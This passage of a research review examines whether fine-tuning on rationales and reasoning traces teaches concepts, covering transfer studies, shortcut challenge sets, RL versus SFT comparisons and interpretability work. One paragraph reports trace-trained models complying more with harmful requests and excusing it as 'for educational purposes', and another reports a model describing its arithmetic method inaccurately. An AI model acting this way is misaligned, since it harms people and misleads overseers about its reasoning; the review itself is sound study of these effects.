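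Correct intermediate steps could also explain why two papers differ on what helps transfer to other kinds of problems. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang et al., 2026) reports that low-quality solutions broadly hurt transfer, while long traces with verified answers consistently helped. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma et al., 2026) found that adding wrong-answer traces to right-answer ones improved it. The paper notes that wrong-answer traces often contain valid intermediate reasoning, and suggests that the variety also kept the model from overfitting. A wrong final answer is therefore a poor sign that a trace is low quality. Ren and colleagues also found that performance on other kinds of problems can fall before it recovers during training, so a short experiment may miss a benefit.

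### Bringing out a skill or teaching one

Fine-tuning teaches a skill if the model could not carry out the procedure before, and only brings it out if the model already could but seldom did. So a model that only needed prompting to use a concept did not learn that concept from the rationales.

Yu and colleagues selected problems that a base model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, which left 444 problems for one model and 643 for another. Training on traces for these problems alone improved the models' scores on other math tests nearly as much as training on a random set of 3,000 problems. Because the models could already solve the selected problems, they can't have gained much from new facts or answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that training on long traces mainly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into step-by-step reasoning.

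Other results support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues got similar gains when they adjusted fewer than 5% of the model's parameters, a method that usually works poorly for adding knowledge. In *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary model that received the opening steps of a reasoning model's trace solved some problems it had previously failed. This result is weaker evidence, since the opening steps may contain the hardest part of the solution.

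However, a model that already solves a problem seven times out of eight might still learn a general habit from a solution to it, such as checking a result or breaking a problem into cases, and then apply that habit to harder problems. Whether this is teaching a skill or bringing one out depends on whether the model could already do these things when it needed to. The experiment with easy problems rules out new facts as the main source of the gain, but not new methods.

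The number puzzle Countdown better shows what happens when a model has little existing skill for training to bring out. The player combines three or four given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. Chandra and colleagues found that none of their three base models could solve any of the test puzzles without examples, and the best solved 16% with four examples in the prompt. Training on wrong-answer traces raised their scores to 16–21%, and training on right-answer traces raised them to 34–38%. On GSM8K, where two of the same models did better before training, wrong-answer traces had worked slightly better than right-answer ones. Correctness seems to matter more when the model has to learn the procedure from the traces. Similarly, the arithmetic networks trained from scratch learned to solve long problems only if their training traces contained enough correct steps.

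The two tasks differ in other ways, though. A Countdown solution has to be exact, so a wrong-answer trace may contain fewer useful steps than one for a word problem. A fairer test would use a single task, damage the traces in the same way and compare models that can already do the task with models that can't.

Researchers also test for new skills by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If training only makes a model more reliable, the trained model should solve few problems that the original could not solve in, say, 100 attempts. In the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which SFT did enlarge the set of solvable problems, and another in which models combined simple skills from their training to solve more complex problems. They also cite a study in which just ten examples with corrupted content substantially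 improved reasoning, which is hard to explain as teaching. They warn that many findings in this field are correlational. For instance, longer traces often also come from a different teacher and have a different structure, so it is hard to tell which of these differences affected the results.

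## Tests with shortcuts removed and tasks changed

In their survey of SFT for reasoning, Yu and colleagues state that training on long rationales teaches a model real problem-solving "rather than exploiting surface-level correlations". Researchers can test this claim with questions where surface correlations lead to the wrong answer, or with tasks that differ from the training task.

### Questions where word overlap misleads

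Suppose the first sentence of a pair is "The adult beside the child holds a stick." It entails "The adult holds a stick" but not "The child holds a stick," though both consist entirely of words from the first sentence. In SNLI, when at least 80% of the words in the second sentence also appear in the first, the label tends to be entailment. A model that has learned only this pattern will label both sentences as entailments and be wrong about the child.

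In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested whether human rationales make models less dependent on such shortcuts. They used six language models with between 140 million and 774 million parameters, small by today's standards. They fine-tuned each model on SNLI and on CommonsenseQA, with and without rationales, and varied the number of training examples. The models wrote the rationale after the answer, so writing it couldn't help them choose the answer.

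They used challenge sets that other researchers had written to catch models relying on shortcuts. In HANS, half the pairs are entailments and half only look like entailments, as in the example with the child. In CAD, people had edited sentence pairs to change the right label. They also used a "hard" subset of the ordinary test questions, on which the known shortcuts pointed to a wrong answer. For SNLI, this subset had 333 pairs. The table shows how many percentage points rationales added to accuracy on the hard subset, with a dash where the change was negligible or too uncertain to count.

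| Model | 1,000 examples | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base (140 million) | +1.4 | −4.5 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| T5-base (220 million) | – | −2.0 | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| GPT-2 medium (345 million) | +3.6 | +1.3 | −1.4 | – |
| BART-large (400 million) | +2.0 | – | – | – |
| T5-large (770 million) | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-2 large (774 million) | +3.6 | – | −2.0 | – |

Rationales tended to help when there was little training data and to hurt when there was more. Within each model family, the larger model usually gained more or lost less. On CommonsenseQA the results were mixed, and most changes on the hard questions were no larger than their margin of error.

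The content of the rationales mattered. When Ross and colleagues trained BART-large on 1,000 SNLI pairs, giving each pair its own rationale produced a gain of 2.0 points, while giving it the rationale for a different pair produced a loss of 2.5. On CommonsenseQA, rationales for why the right option was right raised the model's accuracy by 2.2 points, while rationales for why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1. The difference remained when they cut the rationales to the same maximum length. A person could learn from either kind, but only in the first kind are most of the words about ideas related to the right answer. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 gained almost as much from shuffled rationales as from unshuffled ones, and suggests that the models were learning associations more than arguments.

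All these changes are small compared with how badly the models did on the harder tests. On HANS, where guessing would give 50%, no model scored above 64% without rationales, even after 100,000 training examples, and rationales never added more than 3.4 points. Changes on HANS were also only weakly correlated (0.27) with changes on CAD, the other challenge set.

Size and pretraining mattered far more than rationales. On the hard subset, BART-large scored 80.3% after training on 5,000 examples without rationales, while BART-base needed 100,000 examples to reach 80.7%. A high score on such a test could therefore come mostly from pretraining, so measuring what the rationales contributed requires a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without them.

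### Accuracy and confidence

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, tested a larger model, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, on 18 sets of questions. For each set, they had GPT-3.5 write rationales for 20,000 training examples and kept those that led to the right answer. Training on the rationale followed by the answer, rather than on the answer alone, raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of math problems but lowered it on 11 of the 18 sets.

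Rationales helped most where the model did badly without them. If A is the model's accuracy after training on answers alone, the line that best fits the results is

change in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 · A.

(The paper prints the slope with a plus sign, which would predict a gain on every task.) The predicted change is positive only if A is below about 84%. This might also help explain why rationales stopped helping the smaller models as their training sets grew, because those models were already doing well by then.

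The paper's title also promises a measure of reliability, by which Zhu and colleagues mean calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They asked the model each question ten times and took the most common answer. If seven of the ten answers agreed, the model's confidence was 70%. They then sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = the sum, over all groups, of (share of questions in the group) · |accuracy − average confidence|.

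Rationales gave better calibration than answers alone on 12 of the 18 sets. On the five sets where they helped most, the average calibration error fell from 0.51 to 0.06. For comparison, a model that is 90% confident in every answer but right only 60% of the time has an error of 0.3.

A model can become better calibrated without grasping the concept any better. When it is unsure, a model that writes ten different rationales will often reach different answers, which lowers its confidence, while a model that answers immediately may give the same wrong answer ten times. Both results also came from ordinary test questions, so neither shows whether the model relied on shortcuts.

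### Human highlights and random words

Some annotators explain a label by marking the words that led them to it. Researchers can use these marks to train a network's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each word. Training then reduces

error on the labels + λ · (difference between the network's attention and the human marks),

where λ sets how much the marks count.

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a control that earlier studies had lacked by training some networks to attend to randomly chosen words, avoiding the words people had marked where possible. On sentiment, hate speech and political stance, training with random words often improved results about as much as training with human-marked words, including on text from other sources. This is probably because any such attention target adds noise to training and makes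 the examples harder to memorise. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that the networks could only memorise individual examples, both kinds of target slowed memorisation in much the same way.

The human marks did better than random ones against a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in some of them, giving positive reviews exclamation marks and negative ones question marks. When they altered three quarters of the reviews, the most extreme version, BERT, an older language model that labels text, scored 0.55 on unaltered reviews, on a scale from 0 to 1. One way of training its attention raised this to 0.83 with human-marked words but only to 0.57 with random ones.

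On reviews with the punctuation reversed, however, BERT scored 0.01 at best, so its predictions still followed the punctuation almost every time. A newer model, DeBERTa, improved from 0.05 to 0.37 with human marks and to 0.20 with random words in its best comparison. As in the confounded rooms, a human explanation was most useful when the examples made the wrong feature easy to pick. But here the examples favoured that feature, and the marks only weakened its influence.

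It is hard to tell in advance which highlights will help. A common measure of how informative they are is

sufficiency = (probability of the right label given the full text) − (probability given only the marked words).

A value near or below zero means that the highlighted words are enough on their own. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared this measure with the benefit of training on highlights, using four small models and six collections of text. The measure did not reliably predict which highlights improved the models. Training on highlights sometimes improved results on new topics, depending on the task and the model.

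These two studies trained networks on marked words, which contain much less information than a written rationale. Marking the word "stick", for example, leaves out the fact that a hand holding a stick is not empty.

### New rules for familiar tasks

A model that avoids known shortcuts can still fail to apply what it has learned to a slightly different task. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two tasks whose rules could be changed.

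In the card game, a model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this new rule. Suppose the cards are a jack, a 10, a 3 and an ace, which counts as 1. Under the training rule, 10 + 10 + 3 + 1 is a solution. Under the new rule the jack counts as 11, so a correct solution is (11 + 10 + 3) × 1 instead.

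In the other task, a model followed directions through a city. It gave its moves as compass directions in training and as turns, such as "left" and "slightly right", in the test. Each task had a text-only version and a version with images. For the image versions, the researchers also trained models on black cards and tested them on red ones, and trained models on New York and tested them on other cities.

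They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model, on each task with SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each.

| Change at test time | Starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Turns instead of compass directions, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
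| Turns instead of compass directions, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red cards, images | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| New cities, images | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all, including one that fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. Before the additional SFT, the model could already choose the correct turn most of the time, although its training on this task had used only compass directions, so that ability must have come largely from pretraining. After more SFT, the model probably kept writing compass directions regardless of the instructions in the prompt.

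The title is still too general for these results. After RL, the model failed about 85% of the card games with new values. Chu and colleagues also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. On the text version of the card game, RL gained 6.0 points on the new rule with up to ten rounds of checking, but only 0.5 with one round. RL failed without some SFT first, because the model's rambling answers contained nothing the program could reward. When a model had already had too much SFT, it kept applying the old rule even after RL.

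The study says little about rationales in particular, because, as Ren and colleagues point out, its SFT examples did not contain long traces.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, came closer to testing rationales. They compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models with the models these were built from, and measured how far gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks. For a group of tests, let G be the average of (new score − old score) / old score. Their transferability index is

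100 · G(other tasks) / G(mathematics).

The transfer measure is positive if a model that got better at mathematics also got better at the other tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning had consistently higher values than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, whose values were often negative on tasks that need little reasoning.

Since those models differed in many ways, Huan and colleagues also trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, separately with SFT and RL on the same math problems. For SFT, they used a larger model's reasoning traces that ended in correct answers. For RL, they rewarded only the final answer. Each number below is an average over four tests.

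| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks with little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| SFT on traces | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| RL | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores beside it average 51.0%.)

SFT on traces produced a large gain on other kinds of reasoning, but almost all of it came from a planning test on which the base model scored only 10.7%. On the other three tests, which cover science, medicine and coding, SFT raised the average only from 36.6% to 37.5%, while RL raised it to 46.2%. The planning test also distorts the index, because a low starting score inflates the relative gain. A version of the model trained on shorter solutions improved little at mathematics but got an index of 741.

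The losses on the simpler tasks are also hard to interpret. After SFT, the model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up information. The questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form. That is a defect, but it doesn't show that the model lost the concepts it needed.

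### Longer training and better traces

Ren and colleagues reproduced the weak transfer and showed that it depended on when they stopped training. They trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on 20,480 math problems with long traces. After one pass through the data, the model had improved greatly at mathematics but little at science or coding, and it had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better than the base model at all of these.

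Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of training steps, the model scored 59.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, after eight passes through 2,500 examples, and 46.8% after one pass through 20,000. Its answers grew much longer early in training and shortened again as its scores recovered. Ren and colleagues think a model first picks up the length and wandering style of the traces and only later learns to use them well.

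They also compared different kinds of training text, each with about 20,000 examples.

| Training text | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | Coding | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Math solutions with long traces | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the traces | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
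| Countdown puzzles with long traces | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

The Countdown row is the most informative about what transfers. The traces for these number puzzles contain a lot of trial and error but no science and hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic, so they can't have taught the model the physics or chemistry it needed for GPQA. The model must have learned some way of working from them, such as checking a result or giving up on a bad approach, and its subject knowledge came from pretraining.

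Weaker models benefited less. Training on the same Countdown traces barely improved InternLM2.5-20B's math performance. That model has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but started with lower scores. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the math traces barely improved on any test and kept writing long answers. It seems to have learned to write like a reasoning model without learning to reason better.

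Some of the habits that transferred were undesirable. After training on long math traces, models were more likely to comply with harmful requests. They often justified complying, for example by writing that the information was "for educational purposes". Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the same solutions without traces and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep working around obstacles, and treated their own refusals as obstacles too.

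These benchmarks don't directly test whether a model has acquired the concepts in its training rationales. A rationale about areas contains no concept that a chemistry question requires, so if training on it improves the model's chemistry answers, the model has learned something general about solving problems or about giving answers in the right form. To test a concept, researchers need a new task that still depends on it, as the card game still depends on adding up the cards' values.

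### How much of the difference is due to the data

RL usually involves far more text than SFT. For each problem the model writes several solutions, while a typical SFT set contains only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tried to make the comparison fairer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on math problems, with eight attempts per problem. Its average score on 12 tests of general reasoning rose from 33.8% to 43.8%. They then fine-tuned the original model on different amounts of written solutions:

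- With one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, it improved at mathematics but did worse than the RL model at general reasoning.
- With as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, it came close to the RL model at general reasoning.
- With about 98,000 incorrect solutions added, to match the total number of attempts in RL, it did about as well as the RL model.

Training on solutions from the RL-trained version of the same model led to better general reasoning than training on solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B. With the larger training set, the best mixture took 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from the stronger one, and it produced better general reasoning than RL itself. This weakens the claim that SFT only memorises, but the result still depended on RL, because an RL-trained model wrote most of the solutions.

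To explain the effect of quantity, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the method in each solution. It found 138 methods, many of them rare. Larger training sets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used these methods more often and more successfully on questions outside mathematics. Some of this could be because better models solve more problems by every method.

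Answer format may also affect these scores. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7% and the model trained on single solutions from Qwen3-14B only 1.1%. Random guessing would score higher than 1.1%, so an average that includes this result partly measures whether the model answers in a form the grading program recognises.

### What reinforcement learning transfers

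Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that RL can damage other abilities as well. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 math problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other got worse. SFT on traces from a larger Qwen model lowered Gemma's scores on every test outside mathematics. It raised Qwen's scores on some of those tests, and Qwen did better on GPQA after SFT than its RL versions did.

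They explain this with a simple theory in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose it uses strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and that A and B both work on the training problems. In the theory, RL eliminates C and keeps A and B in their original proportions, so B's share rises to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. On a new task where only B works, the model improves from 30% to 37.5%. On a task where only C works, it falls from 20% to zero. In general, if S is the set of strategies that training favours and M is the set that works on the new task,

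chance of a working strategy after RL = P(S and M) / P(S),

where P gives the original model's probabilities. SFT keeps only the strategies that the examples demonstrate. If the teacher always used A, the model loses B as well, which would explain why SFT often does more harm to other abilities.

Measurements on real models only partly fit this theory. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 solutions to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. But 12.7% of the solutions after RL used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier solutions to that question. On one coding question, all 16 earlier solutions compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the later ones used a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to search.

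This doesn't prove that RL taught the model new strategies, because a strategy that a model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. The theory can't tell us whether it did, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies from the start. The measurements do show that RL can make a rare strategy common, which could be enough for a model to pass a transfer test using only what it learned in pretraining.

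Tests that allow more attempts also leave it unclear whether the training teaches concepts. After RL, the models usually solved more problems on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34.0% to 51.0% within 1,024 tries.

### Stating a concept and using it

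A model trained on rationales gets a lot of practice at stating concepts. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can state a concept can also use it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

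The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were elaborate façades with nothing behind them. Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a function f* that marks every relevant text as a correct or incorrect use. A person who misunderstands the concept has some other function f in mind. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for instance, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, an examiner can choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, such that

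if a person's f agrees with f* on every question in the keystone, then f = f*.

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it correctly answers the questions that would show understanding in a person, but gets the concept wrong elsewhere. An exam written for people therefore works for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. This is why a model's explanations may not be a substitute for a longer examination.

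The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they had it judge whether examples fitted the concept, write new examples and edit existing ones. The table gives the failure rates for four of the models and the average for all seven.

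| Model | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The researchers doubled the error rates in the first column so that 1 would stand for guessing, which would get half of these questions right. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models were wrong about 27% of the time. The rates in the other two columns are not doubled, and there the models failed in two cases out of five.

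DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. If training on traces closed the gap between stating a concept and using it, R1 should have done clearly better than V3. It did somewhat better at judging examples, no better at writing them and worse at editing them. The margins of error are 0.05 to 0.09, so only the difference in editing is reasonably clear. The two models also differ in other parts of their training, which could have affected the results.

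Not every failure should be treated as a missing concept. The argument assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, but students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The formal definition doesn't allow for slips, because a single mistake makes f differ from f*. Some of the tasks also require other skills. Writing an example in game theory may involve keeping a table of payoffs consistent, and whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias is partly a matter of judgement.

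The poem is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4o could define the rhyme scheme and recognize that its own word didn't fit. It had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when writing. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that such failures often come from inconsistency within the model, not only from a wrong idea of the concept. However, the seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models are far more capable, so the failure rates may be much lower now.

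The study also didn't train any models, so it can't show what rationales add. The models' pretraining data presumably included many definitions and examples of haiku and Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows which the models relied on. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a concept, training one model on explanations of it and another on examples, and testing both on new uses. The experiment with the fictional port comes closest to this design, since it compared documents with and without worked cases.

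## What goes on inside models trained on rationales

Test scores can't always show which concept a model is using, so researchers also examine what the network computes between the question and the answer.

### Reading a network and changing it

A transformer processes text in layers. For each token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which the next layer builds on. The network turns the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

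Ye and colleagues looked for a plan in their arithmetic network using probes, which read information from these hidden states. In the stick example, researchers could train a probe to tell whether the person's hands are full. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains that if a simple probe succeeds, this is evidence that the network encodes the information in an easily accessible form. A related tool, the logit lens, applies the network's final output step to a hidden state from a lower layer and shows which token that state makes most likely.

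Neither tool shows that the network uses the information. Patching tests this by moving a hidden state from one run to another. Applied to the stick, the procedure that Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) set out in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* would go like this:

1. Run the network on an ordinary input, such as "An adult holds a stick", and record the hidden states.
2. Change a word so that the answer changes ("An adult sees a stick"), and record the hidden states again.
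3. Repeat the original run, but replace one hidden state with its counterpart from the altered run.

If the answer changes, that hidden state affects it. By testing many hidden states, researchers can map a circuit, the route that information takes from the input to the answer. They can also steer a model by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to its hidden states while it writes.

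### Chains of two facts

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, used these tools to find out what written steps change inside a network. They trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 random facts linking 2,000 entities by 200 kinds of relation. Two facts form a chain if the first ends with the entity that begins the second. For example, Lima is the capital of Peru, and Peru has the Andes as a natural feature. Answering a question about the natural feature of the country whose capital is Lima requires both facts, and Peru is the bridge between them.

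The training set contained every fact on its own, plus about 274,000 chains built from 95% of the facts. The in-distribution test used new chains of those same facts. The out-of-distribution test used chains of the other 2,000 facts, which the network had learned only one at a time.

Some networks were trained to give the final answer directly, and others to write the intermediate step (the bridge) before the answer. An eight-layer network that wrote the bridge solved nearly all the in-distribution chains within about 4,000 training steps and also did well out of distribution. A two-layer version scored 100.0% in distribution and 99.4% out of distribution.

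Without written steps, the results matched those Wang and colleagues had found earlier with the same design. Their network fitted its training data after about 14,000 training steps, but until then it had never solved more than 9.2% of new in-distribution chains. After about 50 times as much training, it solved nearly all of them, a late improvement that researchers call grokking. It still solved no out-of-distribution chains after 2 million training steps.

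Yao and colleagues somewhat overstate how unfamiliar the out-of-distribution chains are when they describe the pairs of relations in them as new. The 200 relations form only 40,000 ordered pairs, so if the researchers divided the facts at random, the training chains would have covered nearly all of these pairs. The out-of-distribution chains are unfamiliar because no training chain used their particular facts.

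### Why writing the bridge helps

Wang and colleagues used patching to explain why their network failed without written steps. Its lower layers found the bridge, which was visible at layer 5, and its upper layers looked up the second fact. The network therefore had to store facts in both places. Training put a fact in the upper layers only if it came second in some training chain, and the 2,000 held-back facts never did. Such a network can get from Lima to Peru, but its upper layers don't contain the fact about the Andes.

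The same circuit helps explain grokking. Memorising every chain means storing about 314,000 items (40,000 facts and 274,000 chains), while keeping two copies of the facts means storing at most 80,000. Training slightly favours simpler solutions, so the method that stores less eventually replaces memorising the chains.

Yao and colleagues found a two-stage circuit in the network that wrote the bridge. In the first stage, the network finds the bridge and writes it down. In the second, it looks up the answer using only the bridge and the remaining relation, not the rest of the question. Because the written bridge enters at the bottom layer, the network can use one store of facts for both lookups. This would explain why it can also chain the held-back facts.

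The bridge appeared at layer 3 for in-distribution chains, compared with layer 5 in the network without written steps. Yao and colleagues suggest that this leaves more layers to look up the other fact. But the network does that in a new pass after writing the bridge, so it has all eight layers anyway. For out-of-distribution chains, the bridge did not appear until layer 5, and the network still did well.

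Yao and colleagues conclude that training on traces internalises the steps. Their circuit only partly supports this, because its second stage normally takes the bridge from the text. But in one test they replaced the bridge with a blank and ran the input through the layers twice, and the network could still find the answer, so the extra pass may matter more than writing out the bridge.

The network had not learned a general rule for following chains. After training on two-fact chains, it could not solve three-fact chains directly, but it succeeded when the researchers split them into overlapping two-fact questions. When the researchers included three-fact chains in training, the network solved over 90% of new ones and had a three-stage circuit.

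Errors in the training chains did much more harm in some places than in others. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy for the two-layer network.

| Share of training chains with an error | Wrong final answer | Wrong bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.8% | 51.3% |
| 20% | 77.6% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 49.1% | 0.3% |

Wrong final answers mainly damaged the circuit's second stage, while a wrong bridge sends the network to the wrong fact from the start. A pretrained model was far less sensitive to errors in its training data. Qwen2.5-3B scored 69.4% on GSM8K after Yao and colleagues fine-tuned it on clean math solutions, and 68.8% after they fine-tuned it on solutions with the highest level of damage to the mathematical expressions. This fits the earlier evidence that faulty steps do less harm when a model can already do the task.

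### The same scores with different circuits

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers whose layers share one set of weights, so the upper layers don't need their own copy of the facts. One such network eventually learned to chain the held-back facts without written steps, and the logit lens showed the correct bridge in its middle layers. Another network, trained on extra chains in which the held-back facts came second, also reached high accuracy, but its answers did not depend on a correct bridge in the middle layers.

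The difference mattered when He and colleagues taught both networks 2,000 new facts. The network with the bridge could often use a new fact immediately when it came first in a chain. The other memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. Evidence from inside the networks had pointed to a weakness that the original test missed, as an internalist would hope. But when the new fact came second in the chain, the network with the bridge still failed, even though it found the right bridge.

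### Adding one way and explaining another

Random facts leave a network little choice of method, because it has to look up both. Arithmetic allows many more. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), part of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word. They traced its answer, 95, through features, which are patterns of internal activity that often have a recognisable meaning. Two paths ran in parallel:

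- The rough path combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and gave a sum near 92.
- The exact path combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and gave a sum ending in 5.

Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation was partly right, since the model does look up 6 + 9, but the rest describes the method taught in school.

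The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal steps led to correct predictions. Neither process requires the method to match the explanation. People carry because they work on one column at a time, whereas a network can estimate the size of the sum and work out its last digit at the same time.

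By the definition of concept acquisition used here, the model may understand addition even though it misdescribed its method, because it applied addition in text that looked nothing like an arithmetic problem. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted an end time in a table of astronomical measurements and the publication year of a journal volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

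This is one sum in a model from 2024, but other models also add in ways that textbooks don't teach. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) describes a module in Llama 3.1 8B that computes several remainders in parallel, such as those after division by 2, 5 and 10. The model also uses this module to find the month six months after August, adding 8 and 6 and converting 14 to February. Goodfire changed the month the model gave by steering the module's output, but only with values many times larger than those that occur naturally.

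Claude gave its explanation after its answer, but reasoning written before an answer may not fully record the computation either. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models' internal computation during written reasoning as a mixture of sequential steps, parallel shortcuts and occasional rationalisation after the fact.

### A readable signal that did not help

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal signal of whether a trace is on the right track. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer on ChainSearch, a version of the Countdown puzzle. The puzzle's traces list each move and mark every return to an earlier position. For example, the search has to go back if only 3 and 450 are left and the target is 425.

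Probes could predict from the hidden states whether a trace would end in a correct answer. They did better than chance early in the trace. By the end, given one successful and one failed trace, they scored the successful one higher about 94% of the time.

Nwadike and colleagues then tried to steer the network towards correct answers, using directions from the probes and from two other methods. In one comparison on 256 problems, the best attempt corrected five wrong answers and made three correct ones wrong. Steering along the probe's directions at all 22 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, corrected three answers and spoiled seven. Steering more often mainly spoiled more answers.

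A probe can therefore find information that can't be used to improve the answers. The network may still use that information, just as a driver relies on a fuel gauge even though moving the needle doesn't fill the tank. A more direct test would be to check whether a signal of failure makes the network backtrack. Steering did change how often it backtracked, but didn't consistently improve its reasoning.

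The paper's example of a dead end is also wrong. The numbers left are 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, and the target of 425 can still be reached: 10 ÷ 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 ÷ 2 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. If the training labels for the probes contain similar mistakes, the results on dead ends are less reliable, but those on final answers are unaffected.

Other interventions have worked better. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patched individual hidden states from written traces into new runs, and recovered the right answer even from some traces that ended in a wrong one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such states to build a separate direction for each question. Steering with these directions gave more right answers than the original traces, but the method sorts the states by what happens after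 patching, which presumably requires knowing the right answer beforehand.

### Before and after training on traces

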